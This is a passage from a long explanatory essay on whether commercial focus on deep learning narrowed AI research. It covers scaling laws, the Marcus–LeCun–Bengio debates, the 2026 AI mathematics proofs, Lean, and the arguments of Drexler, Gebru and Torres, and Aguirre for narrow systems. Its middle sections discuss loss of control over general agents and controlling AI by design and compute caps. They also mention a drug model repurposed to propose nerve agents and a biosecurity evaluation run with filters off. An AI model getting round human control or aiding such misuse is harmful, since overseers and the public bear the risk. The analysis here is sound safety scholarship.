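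These returns diminish steeply, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. But the loss fell smoothly over many orders of magnitude of computation, so a laboratory could train small models and extrapolate to estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. Few rival research programmes could offer investors similar predictability, which gives companies a sensible reason to concentrate on one approach.

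The formula cannot hold forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. In 2022 a DeepMind team added a constant for the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The team also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Its own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a 280-billion-parameter model that had used about the same computation, because Chinchilla had trained on far more text. Some of the progress that people credit to scale came from dividing computation better between model size and training data.

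A smooth fall in loss does not by itself predict when a model will be able to multiply or prove a theorem. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one word in a million depends on multiplication, a model can master multiplication with no visible effect on the average. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps, so steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in the whole task. If, as LeCun assumes, errors are independent and any error is fatal, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 0.003% to 37% and then to 90%.

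This should have made both sides more cautious. Critics could not infer from GPT-2's mistakes what its successors would get wrong, and defenders could not predict any particular ability from the loss curve. Researchers have to test separately whether robustness improves as the loss falls.

### The replies to Marcus

Deep-learning researchers were answering Marcus before they had this evidence. Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the NIPS machine-learning conference, responded on Twitter a day after Marcus's ten-point critique appeared in January 2018, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Dietterich objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation from that representation, and it worked better than anything classical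 symbolic AI had produced.

Dietterich called deep learning a new style of programming, "differentiable programming". Engineers assemble reusable parts, such as convolution and memory units, and training sets the numbers inside them. The output has to change smoothly with those numbers so that backpropagation can adjust them. LeCun agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs labelled examples. He also said Marcus's paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

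LeCun's distinction turned out to matter because language models do most of their learning from unlabelled text. If deep learning covers anything that engineers can build from differentiable parts, as Dietterich defines it, its failures in 2018 are weak evidence of its limits, but its defenders' claim that deep learning will be enough also becomes very hard to test.

Bengio took the criticism more seriously. In December 2019 he proposed moving from "system 1" to "system 2" deep learning, borrowing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* (2020) describes his aim as a new generation of neural networks that could handle compositionality (combining familiar parts in new ways), unfamiliar data and causal structure. These are largely the problems Marcus complained about, but Bengio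 hoped to fix them within deep learning.

On 23 December, twelve days after that talk, Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal for two hours. Bengio mentioned techniques for passing variables by name, so that one part of a network could signal to another which thing a value belongs to. Marcus recognised this as a standard device from older programming languages and welcomed it as a sign that relations between the two sides were improving. He also liked Bengio's ideas for learning causes and modular structure, but doubted they would be enough.

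In *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, Smith (2020) reported that the two found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed about terminology and history. The argument over terms continued in writing, and the debate's web page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five replies between 26 December and New Year's Day, including Bengio's definition of deep learning.

Defenders of deep learning disagreed about whether it had to be based on the brain. In the debate recorded in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, Marcus said that Bengio had named only one commitment of deep learning, that it be neurologically based. Lange, who ran AI at the games-software company Unity, compared copying the brain to building a mechanical horse when the goal is faster transport. He thought a suitable network with enough data could learn abstractions that people cannot interpret.

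Hinton made the boldest claim. *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay by Marcus in Noema, quotes him as saying in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. But he did not deny that intelligence needs something like symbols. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, a survey of hybrid research by Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), quotes his view that networks can have many attributes of symbols without the explicit representations of classical AI. On that view, a network that learned to reason symbolically would be a success for deep learning, but Marcus would count it as a success for symbols, so it could not settle their dispute.

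In a 2022 exchange with Marcus, the blogger Scott Alexander turned from definitions to the track record. He pointed out that GPT-3 could answer many of the questions Marcus had used to show GPT-2's weaknesses, and that an updated GPT-3 could answer many that the first version had got wrong. He expected larger models to handle the next list too. Marcus answered that particular mistakes mattered less than the lack of understanding behind them. Alexander replied that people without schooling also tend to struggle with abstract hypothetical questions, so a good pattern-learner might acquire abstract reasoning. His forecast about the lists was testable, unlike most of the earlier exchange, and it has held up well.

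### From predicting text to proving theorems

Trick questions are a poor test of generality because developers can train on them once critics have published them. Open problems in mathematics are a better test because there is no known answer to copy. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating the model, and it routinely tests models on open problems during development. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. OpenAI did not build a separate system for each problem, as engineers once did for each game.

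The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 papers covering 372 problems. By OpenAI's own tally, 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells to the public. Leech and colleagues estimate that this much computation would cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

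One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle about colouring dots, some of which are joined by lines. Each line has a rule by which the colour of one dot fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by picking a colour for one dot, following the lines, and starting again with another colour if that fails. But Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles where no colouring obeys more than 1%. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which no one has found an efficient method.

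Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than a standard technique gives is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper horribly written and needed another AI model to extract its main claims. Poor exposition is a problem for mathematicians, but a new construction is hard to explain as a recombination of surface patterns.

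On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a formal proof. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that any method would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, but the number of steps the new algorithm needs grows more slowly than that for every such c. The result does not settle whether P equals NP.

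The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below x differs from a known estimate by at most roughly the square root of x. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the search towards another setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. Compared with the October papers, this is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, but stronger evidence of what a mathematician can do with one.

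Together, these results make it very hard to argue that commercial language models are narrow pattern-matchers. Companies trained the models to be sold as assistants and programmers, and the models also became able to do research. This is the defenders' best answer to the claim that commercial work diverts AI research from general systems. The money went into a general method, and the critics' preferred route has produced no comparable general system.

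New proofs require open-ended invention, but mathematics favours these models in one respect, because a proof is either valid or not and checking one is usually far easier than finding it. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, which is a very good result when mathematicians can set the failures aside. An engineer on Apollo 13 could not have used a filter design with a 9% chance of working without a way to test it first. Marcus's distinction between closed and open domains therefore still holds in a narrower form, between work that can be dependably checked and work that cannot.

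### Does a proof checker make a hybrid?

Many of the proofs come with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. The program does not learn, and its rules apply to any statement, so it is pure symbol manipulation. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives its length as 17 million lines, likely more than people had ever written in Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers the next day.

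Critics can therefore say that the great successes of 2026 are hybrids. Marcus could agree without broadening his definition. In 2020 he counted Google Search as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts. He also counted OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot hand, which used a conventional algorithm to choose the moves, though OpenAI had not presented it as a hybrid.

The October papers fit this description less well than the Riemann proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper proves Lech's multiplicity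 conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The blogger's impression is that OpenAI published before some formalisations were complete.

This suggests that the model often found an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and that any formal version came later. A checker may still have helped during training or the search. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much such help mattered.

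The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a cleaner comparison. In 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof, a system built to find proofs in Lean, together with a hybrid program for geometry. The pair scored 28 of 42 points, enough for silver, but people had to translate the problems into formal language and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* records, a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in plain English, within the contestants' time limit and without tools. The problems differed between the years, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a model without a proof checker like Lean had clearly reached the level of systems designed around one.

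Systems designed around a checker can still work very well. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and develops a formal proof while a separate checker verifies every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver has sometimes solved an open research problem in about 24 hours without human help.

The word "hybrid" covers designs that differ in where the symbols are and who put them there:

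| System | Where the symbols are | What the engineers built in |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A search through moves calls on neural networks to judge positions | The search and the rules of Go |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Logical statements form part of the training loss | The logic and the link to the network |
| AxiomProver | The model works in Lean throughout | A process organised around the checker |
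| General language model using Lean | The model writes formal code when that is useful | Access to the checker |

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, wanted debate in the 2020s to centre on a similar distinction, between neural and symbolic modules that communicate and deeper integration in which one representation translates into the other. They saw practical value in loose connections and scientific value in integration. At the far end of the range are models that only take in symbols and put out symbols. Wang and colleagues list GPT-3 there, and note that such systems may not strictly count as neurosymbolic at all.

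A language model that calls Lean has the symbolic tools that Marcus asked for, and one that runs a calculator more or less has them too. Such models lack the built-in knowledge and cognitive models that he also wanted, but general models reached research-level mathematics without them. Companies routinely connect models to existing software to improve their products, so only building in the knowledge and cognitive models would have required a big shift in research effort.

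Lean's history partly supports the critics. Leonardo de Moura started the proof checker at Microsoft Research in 2013, outside deep learning, and mathematicians, many of them volunteers, built its main library. When language models became good enough to use a proof checker, one was ready because people had spent years working outside the fashionable field. This favours keeping some variety in research, but it also shows that the deep-learning boom did not end support for every alternative, and that a company funded this one at the start.

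The checker also supports the critics' argument in a way that scale has not, by giving a guarantee about the output of a system that offers none itself. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, and people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena recommends such tests for any AI-generated Lean code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who work on Lean and its library, call AI remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally", but fear that a hasty effort to formalise everything would do lasting damage. Outside mathematics and software, few people can write a formal statement of what they want.

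### Sutton's doubts about language models

Defenders of language models often cite Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but he no longer sides with them. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the models a dead end. He argued that they learn to imitate what people say rather than learning from the results of their own actions. He also said they have no real goal in the world, and so no basis for judging whether an action was right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

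The basis for this criticism was already in the 2019 essay, where Sutton wrote that AI agents should be able to discover as people can, rather than contain what people have discovered. Human text is a record of those discoveries. Language models trained on it use huge amounts of computation, as he recommended, but they also absorb more human knowledge than any hand-built system did.

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had set out an alternative that spring in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They gave the early example of AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated some 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. In their account, the proving system matters as a source of experience. Marcus could describe the same system as the symbolic half of a hybrid, so AlphaProof doesn't favor either view over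 the other.

The successes of 2026 make it hard to call language models a "dead end" in what they can achieve. The Unique Games proof was not in any text that a model could have imitated. But developers now follow training on text with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, which is a form of the experience Sutton wanted. The models may have succeeded because their training moved closer to what he proposed. His complaint that they do not keep learning from their work is stronger, because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed during use. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game within a session, but it has to learn them again the next time unless it keeps notes or its developers retrain it.

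## The case that narrow systems are the safer aim

Marcus, LeCun and Sutton disagree about the route to general AI, but all three want researchers to find one. Other critics think general systems are themselves the danger and research should stay with narrow ones. Their view reverses the complaint of 2018. If they are right, a company that kept its best engineers on click prediction was slowing the development of dangerous general systems, and the trouble began when companies lost interest in narrow ones.

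### What a narrow system can achieve

The usual example is DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a 2020 competition on structures that were not yet public, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

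It is hard to see how AlphaFold could get out of control. It outputs coordinates and has no means of acting on them, and a biologist who needs to be sure of a prediction can test it by experiment.

AlphaFold also uses deep learning, and it came from a commercial laboratory whose stated aim was general intelligence. People who prefer narrow systems therefore object more to the industry's goal than to its method, unlike Marcus. But protein structure prediction had advantages that most problems lack. Biologists had spent decades filling a public database with measured structures, whereas no comparable database exists for a task like running an accounts department. Anyone could also score a prediction by comparing it with the protein's real structure.

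### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could have nearly everything they want from general AI without building a general agent. He was responding to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues long-range goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better. He proposed a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Together they would cover any task a customer might bring, without any single agent being general.

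Drexler's main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, outputs a translation, and stops. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its work, so the best system might contain more knowledge of the world than any person has. Its task would still give it no reason to make plans about the world. Drexler added that strong optimisation, which many safety researchers feared, can act as a constraint. If engineers optimise the system for both quality and low cost, it will use its computation only for translating.

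Drexler proposed that an AI service would develop new services. He reasoned that AI can gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, so AI will speed up that research. Each improvement would help produce the next, but this would happen in a development process that engineers can inspect, not inside a product already in use. The products would stay stable, so engineers could test them before release. Since such a process could supply any new ability on request, Drexler concluded that self-modifying general agents offer "no compelling value" and that few people would have a reason to build them.

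Drexler was right that AI would help to build AI and that the products would stay largely fixed in use. But companies sell one model that translates, tutors and programs, rather than a separate system for each job, and they let it act over many steps. Drexler could accept a translation service built on a language model, since he allowed broad knowledge inside a bounded task. The bound would then depend on how a company deploys the model rather than on what the model can do, and a company can change its deployment quickly.

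Drexler wrote that AI services would ease the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it, and that researchers needed to study how to keep a combination of services from behaving like an agent.

### Testing a system that has no defined scope

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres expressed a similar preference for narrow systems, on engineering grounds. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an account of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in the field. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has reprinted, they argue that engineers can evaluate systems built for specific applications by standard principles, but cannot appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper also titled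 *The TESCREAL Bundle*, likewise attributes the difficulty to the system's "undefined" applications.

A simple calculation shows why scope matters. Suppose testers try a system on n typical cases and it never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about

p ≈ 3/n

If a system translates 3,000 medicine leaflets without error, testers can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than one leaflet in a thousand. The calculation works only if the test cases are representative of the cases the system will handle later. Testers can collect a representative sample of medicine leaflets, but not of everything people will ask a general assistant to do. Even if a general assistant translates 3,000 leaflets correctly, that reveals little about how it will handle a bank account. NIST's definition of reliability likewise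 covers only given conditions.

The argument is sound but easy to overstate. A hospital that wants a general model to summarise patient records can define that use and test for it. Testers can also start from a hazard. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how a biosecurity team examined an OpenAI model with its biological content filters turned off to find out how much it could help someone misuse biology. Neither approach covers uses or hazards that nobody thought of, and this is where Gebru and Torres's argument is strongest. But the conditions a narrow system will face can also be hard to define. A self-driving car has one task, yet its engineers cannot list everything that may appear on a road.

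Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, and those ideologies to Anglo-American eugenics. The engineering argument doesn't depend on this history, so a reader who rejects the history can still question what a developer means by calling an undefined system safe.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worries that machines will replace humanity, a prospect that Gebru and Torres regard with suspicion. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) breaks AGI into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at tasks). A self-driving car has autonomy and intelligence but little generality. AlphaFold has only intelligence. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had generality and some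 intelligence but acted only when instructed. Aguirre thinks the serious danger lies in systems that are high in all three, a combination that until recently only people had.

Part of his reasoning is that narrow systems are more predictable. A strong chess program makes moves that nobody can foresee, or else people could beat it, but it will only play chess. A general system can surprise its makers with its scope and behaviour as well as its results. OpenAI trained GPT-4 largely to predict text, and it developed abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

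Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes that governments block uncontrollable AGI while people go on building many other forms of AI. Aguirre's preferred "Tool AI" is not limited to single tasks and may include a general model of roughly human ability, provided that people keep guaranteed control of it. To enforce this, he proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run a system, and strict liability for harm done by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Because only a few companies make the specialised chips, governments could check compliance with the caps through them.

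Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the caps to hold ability constant, a weakness Aguirre partly acknowledges. Autonomy is also an awkward property to base a law on, because it is easy to add. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent with a software wrapper.

Aguirre's account of the market is more convincing than that of Drexler, who saw little reason for anyone to build general agents. Aguirre answers that a company will pay only modestly for a tool that makes a worker more productive, but will pay thousands of dollars a year for a system that replaces the worker. Labour accounts for a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. A worker's job is usually a loose collection of tasks, some unforeseen, so a replacement needs generality and autonomy as well as skill.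 Customers want both, and a company that offered only bounded tools would lose business to one that offered more, which is why Aguirre turns to governments.

In Aguirre's view, commerce does divert AI research, but away from dependable tools and towards general replacements for people.

### General models in the protein laboratory

If narrow systems always did their own jobs much better than general ones, customers might accept using dozens of them. Protein design is a good test of whether they do, because until recently only specialised models were used for it. The task is roughly the reverse of AlphaFold's. The designer starts with a function, such as binding a particular target protein, and looks for a new protein that will perform it.

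In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the experiments. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support the contact. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a 19% success rate.

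GPT-6 did better at changing the sequences of existing proteins. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. MotifBench is a computational test of designing a protein around a required feature. An unreleased OpenAI model produced acceptable structures on 43.7% of its attempts, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet confirmed the benchmark designs.

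The specialised models therefore still do better in the experiment that matters most to a drug developer, though 10.9% and 19% are only roughly comparable because the targets differed. This advantage looks temporary, because a company that already pays for a general model will soon have little reason to maintain a separate one for a slightly better hit rate.

*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an Anthropic campaign in which the company's Claude models chose, installed and ran the specialised design programs that biologists already use. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and Claude found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

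This looks like Drexler's world of specialised services, except that a general agent orders and combines them. This arrangement also weakens the argument that narrow tools are safe because they are narrow. RFdiffusion is of limited use to someone who cannot install it, choose a target or interpret the output. Claude can do all of that for a person with no training in biology. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could also reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design work. Once such agents exist, a lack of expertise no longer does much to limit the misuse of narrow tools.

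### Harm from narrow systems

Narrow systems could do serious harm even without a general agent to run them. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a model they used to look for new drugs. The model normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. When the researchers reversed the penalty, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The model was neither autonomous nor general, but it did its one job well after people changed the goal.

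Drexler expected this kind of trouble, warning that AI services could strengthen bad actors, disrupt society and lead to seductive and addictive products. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise thought that services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but that malicious people could still misuse them. Facebook's click predictors are a milder example of the harm services can do.

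The main danger that narrow systems avoid is a machine pursuing a bad goal by means nobody anticipated. The value of avoiding this danger depends on how likely one thinks it is. People who mainly fear loss of control have good reason to prefer a world of narrow systems, though those who mainly fear engineered pathogens may take little comfort in one with excellent narrow biology tools.

### Whether a delay would have helped

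Aguirre thinks people could perhaps adapt to general AI, but only with "*much* more time". If so, it matters whether commercial interest in deep learning sped up or delayed general AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of *differential technological development* in 2002 and expanded on it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up technologies that reduce such threats. Bostrom doubted that anyone could hold back a useful technology forever, so he focused on the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it arrives a year before the disease than a year after.

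For general AI, the protective technology is the knowledge of how to make it safe. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe when general AI arrives is

R = m × (½)^(t/h)

Here m is the method's risk with no safety research, t is the number of years of safety research before general AI arrives, and h is the number of years this research takes to halve the risk. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose, as in the complaint, that commerce delayed general AI, so that it arrives through deep learning in year 20 but would have arrived through the neglected methods in year 10 without the commercial focus. Let m be 40% for deep learning.

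| m for the neglected methods | Years to halve the risk | Risk with commercial focus | Risk without it | The diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 10% | 20% | helped |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 5% | hurt |
| 30% | 10 | 10% | 15% | helped |
| 30% | 40 | 28% | 25% | hurt |

When the methods are equally risky, the delay halves the danger, so the diversion improves safety. When the neglected methods start out a quarter as risky, the diversion increases the danger despite the delay. The last two rows differ only in the speed of safety research, but the answer flips. With a ten-year halving time, the neglected methods would have to start less than half as risky as deep learning to make up for arriving a decade earlier. With a forty-year halving time, being 16% less risky would be enough.

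If Chollet is right that OpenAI set general AI back by five to ten years, the delay may therefore have made the world safer.

More probably, commercial money brought general systems forward. Suppose the dates in the example are swapped, so that deep learning arrives in year 10 and the neglected methods would have arrived in year 20. With equal values of m and a ten-year halving time, commercial focus then doubles the risk, from 10% to 20%. Deep learning would have to start less than half as risky as its rivals for commercial focus to reduce the risk. This is a better argument against commercial focus than the one its critics usually give, but it works only if deep learning succeeded.

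Waiting also carries risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose that other disasters, such as nuclear war, have a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation in any year, and that general AI would prevent them once it arrived safely. Ten more years of waiting would then add about 5 percentage points of risk, which almost cancels the benefit of the delay in the third row of the table.

The most doubtful assumption is that every year of safety research is equally useful. Researchers in 1990 could have worked on the safety of general AI for a decade and learned little that applies to a language model, because they had no language model to study. If most of the useful work requires fairly capable systems, a delay before those systems exist achieves very little. A pause afterward could achieve much more, because researchers could study the systems while nobody was rushing to build the next ones.

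## Has AI research narrowed, and did companies cause it?

Commercial incentives could have wasted years of AI research, or allowed more time for safety work, only if they changed what researchers worked on. Economists have good reasons to expect markets to narrow research. There is strong evidence that AI research has concentrated on deep learning, but much weaker evidence that companies caused this.

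### Why a market might settle on one method

A new technology costs a lot to develop and little to copy, which favours the design that already has the most customers. A popular design also attracts tools, suppliers and trained workers, which make it more appealing to new customers. Economists call it lock-in when a design stays dominant because switching is costly, even if another would be better.

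The usual example of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and that offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Other economists later disputed that rival layouts were much faster, so lock-in may have done little harm in this case. The light-water nuclear reactor is a stronger example. Robin Cowan traced its dominance to early military demand, which left power companies with a design less suited to civilian use. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, cite both cases in asking whether the same is happening to AI.

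A model by the economist Brian Arthur shows how lock-in can begin. Suppose a researcher gets a benefit a from using method A and b from using method B, plus r for every colleague who already uses the same method. A researcher who prefers B will still choose A once

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / r

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users. If b exceeds a by 10 and each colleague adds 0.1, a lead of just over 100 users is enough. After that, nobody with the same preference or a weaker one chooses B, so A's lead keeps growing. Chance may decide which method gets ahead first.

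In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker described AI's version of this as a "hardware lottery", in which an idea can succeed because the available chips, software and data happen to suit it. Engineers had developed the graphics chips behind AlexNet for video games. After AlexNet, investors paid for more data and better chips, which strengthened deep learning's lead. Sutton could reply that making good use of cheap computation is a merit, whatever the chips were originally made for. Deep learning's initial hardware advantage also came from the games industry, before AI companies had much influence over the hardware.

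Firms may also neglect a method because somebody else would get the benefit. In a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and working on an alternative that people may want later. In an invented example, an improvement to the dominant method earns $10 million now. An improvement to the alternative would be worth $100 million if the field switched, and the chance of a switch is 20%, so its expected value is $20 million. But there is a 75% chance that by then someone else will have built on the improvement and taken the profit. The inventor therefore expects only $5 million from the alternative and works on the dominant method, although the alternative's expected value to society is twice as high.

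Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017) studied research in which each discovery leads to others. In their model, firms race towards the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect lines of work with larger long-term benefits.

University researchers who need publications before a tenure decision also have reason to choose the dominant method. A very large company may even be better placed to fund an alternative. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) points out that technology giants can capture many of the benefits of basic research that usually go to others, for example by hiring people who learned from it or buying start-ups that use it. In the invented example, a company sure of keeping the whole $20 million would choose the alternative. The models therefore predict the most narrowing when several firms compete closely. That condition fits the language-model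 companies since ChatGPT better than it fits Google or Facebook in 2015.

### Counting topics in 1.84 million papers

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research had narrowed. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with four of the site's subject categories, noted which terms were unusually common there, and searched the other categories for papers with many of the same terms. This gave them around 100,000 papers, according to *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an OECD essay about the study.

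They then used a topic model, a program that links words appearing in the same abstracts and divides the resulting network into clusters, or topics. One topic contains the words "conversion", "revenue", "ads" and "click". The program produced 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too generic or too small to interpret. Every paper has a mixture of topics, so adding up the mixtures gives each topic's share of the field.

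The study uses three kinds of diversity measure. Balance depends only on how evenly research is spread over the topics. Weitzman's measure depends only on how different the topics are from each other. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two different topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum counts each pair once. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same papers.

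Suppose a field has only three topics: vision, language and logic. Vision and language are close (d = 0.2), and logic is far from both (d = 0.8). If the topics have equal shares, the product of any two shares is 1/9, so D is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 9 = 0.20. The table compares this field with two uneven ones. Concentration, one of the study's measures of balance, is the sum of the squared shares. A higher number means less balance.

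| Vision | Language | Logic | Concentration | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The two uneven fields are equally concentrated, but the index falls by almost half when logic is the small topic and most research is in vision and language. When language is the small topic, the index rises slightly because most of the research is in two very different areas. Weitzman's measure would be the same in every row because the distances don't change.

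Klinger and colleagues' results show stagnation in the diversity of AI research more than narrowing. In the real data, balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. They generally found the same rise and levelling off when they repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, with a different topic model, and with samples of 1,000 papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end.

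The index rose during the years when deep learning became dominant, so critics should be cautious about relying on it. Because it is based on topics, it can rise even while researchers converge on a single technique. For example, a neural network that predicts clicks and one that reads MRI scans belong to different topics. Marcus complained about techniques, and the changing mix of topics is better evidence about those than the index is. Topics typical of computer vision and language grew rapidly, while those typical of arXiv's general AI category, which leans towards symbolic methods, became less prominent.

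The definition of distance causes another problem. If many researchers began combining language models with proof checkers, the two topics would appear together more often, which would shrink the distance between them. The index could then fall because of the kind of recombination that Klinger and colleagues give as a reason to value diversity.

A method's share of a field can also fall while the number of papers using it rises. If the share halves while the field grows tenfold, five times as many papers use the method. AI research has grown quickly, with 94% of the AI papers in the study appearing after 2012 and 60% after 2018. Klinger and colleagues accept that their measures may underestimate the range of ideas explored by a growing community. The number of people working on a method matters more than its share if progress depends on having enough people to sustain it.

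### Are companies narrower than universities?

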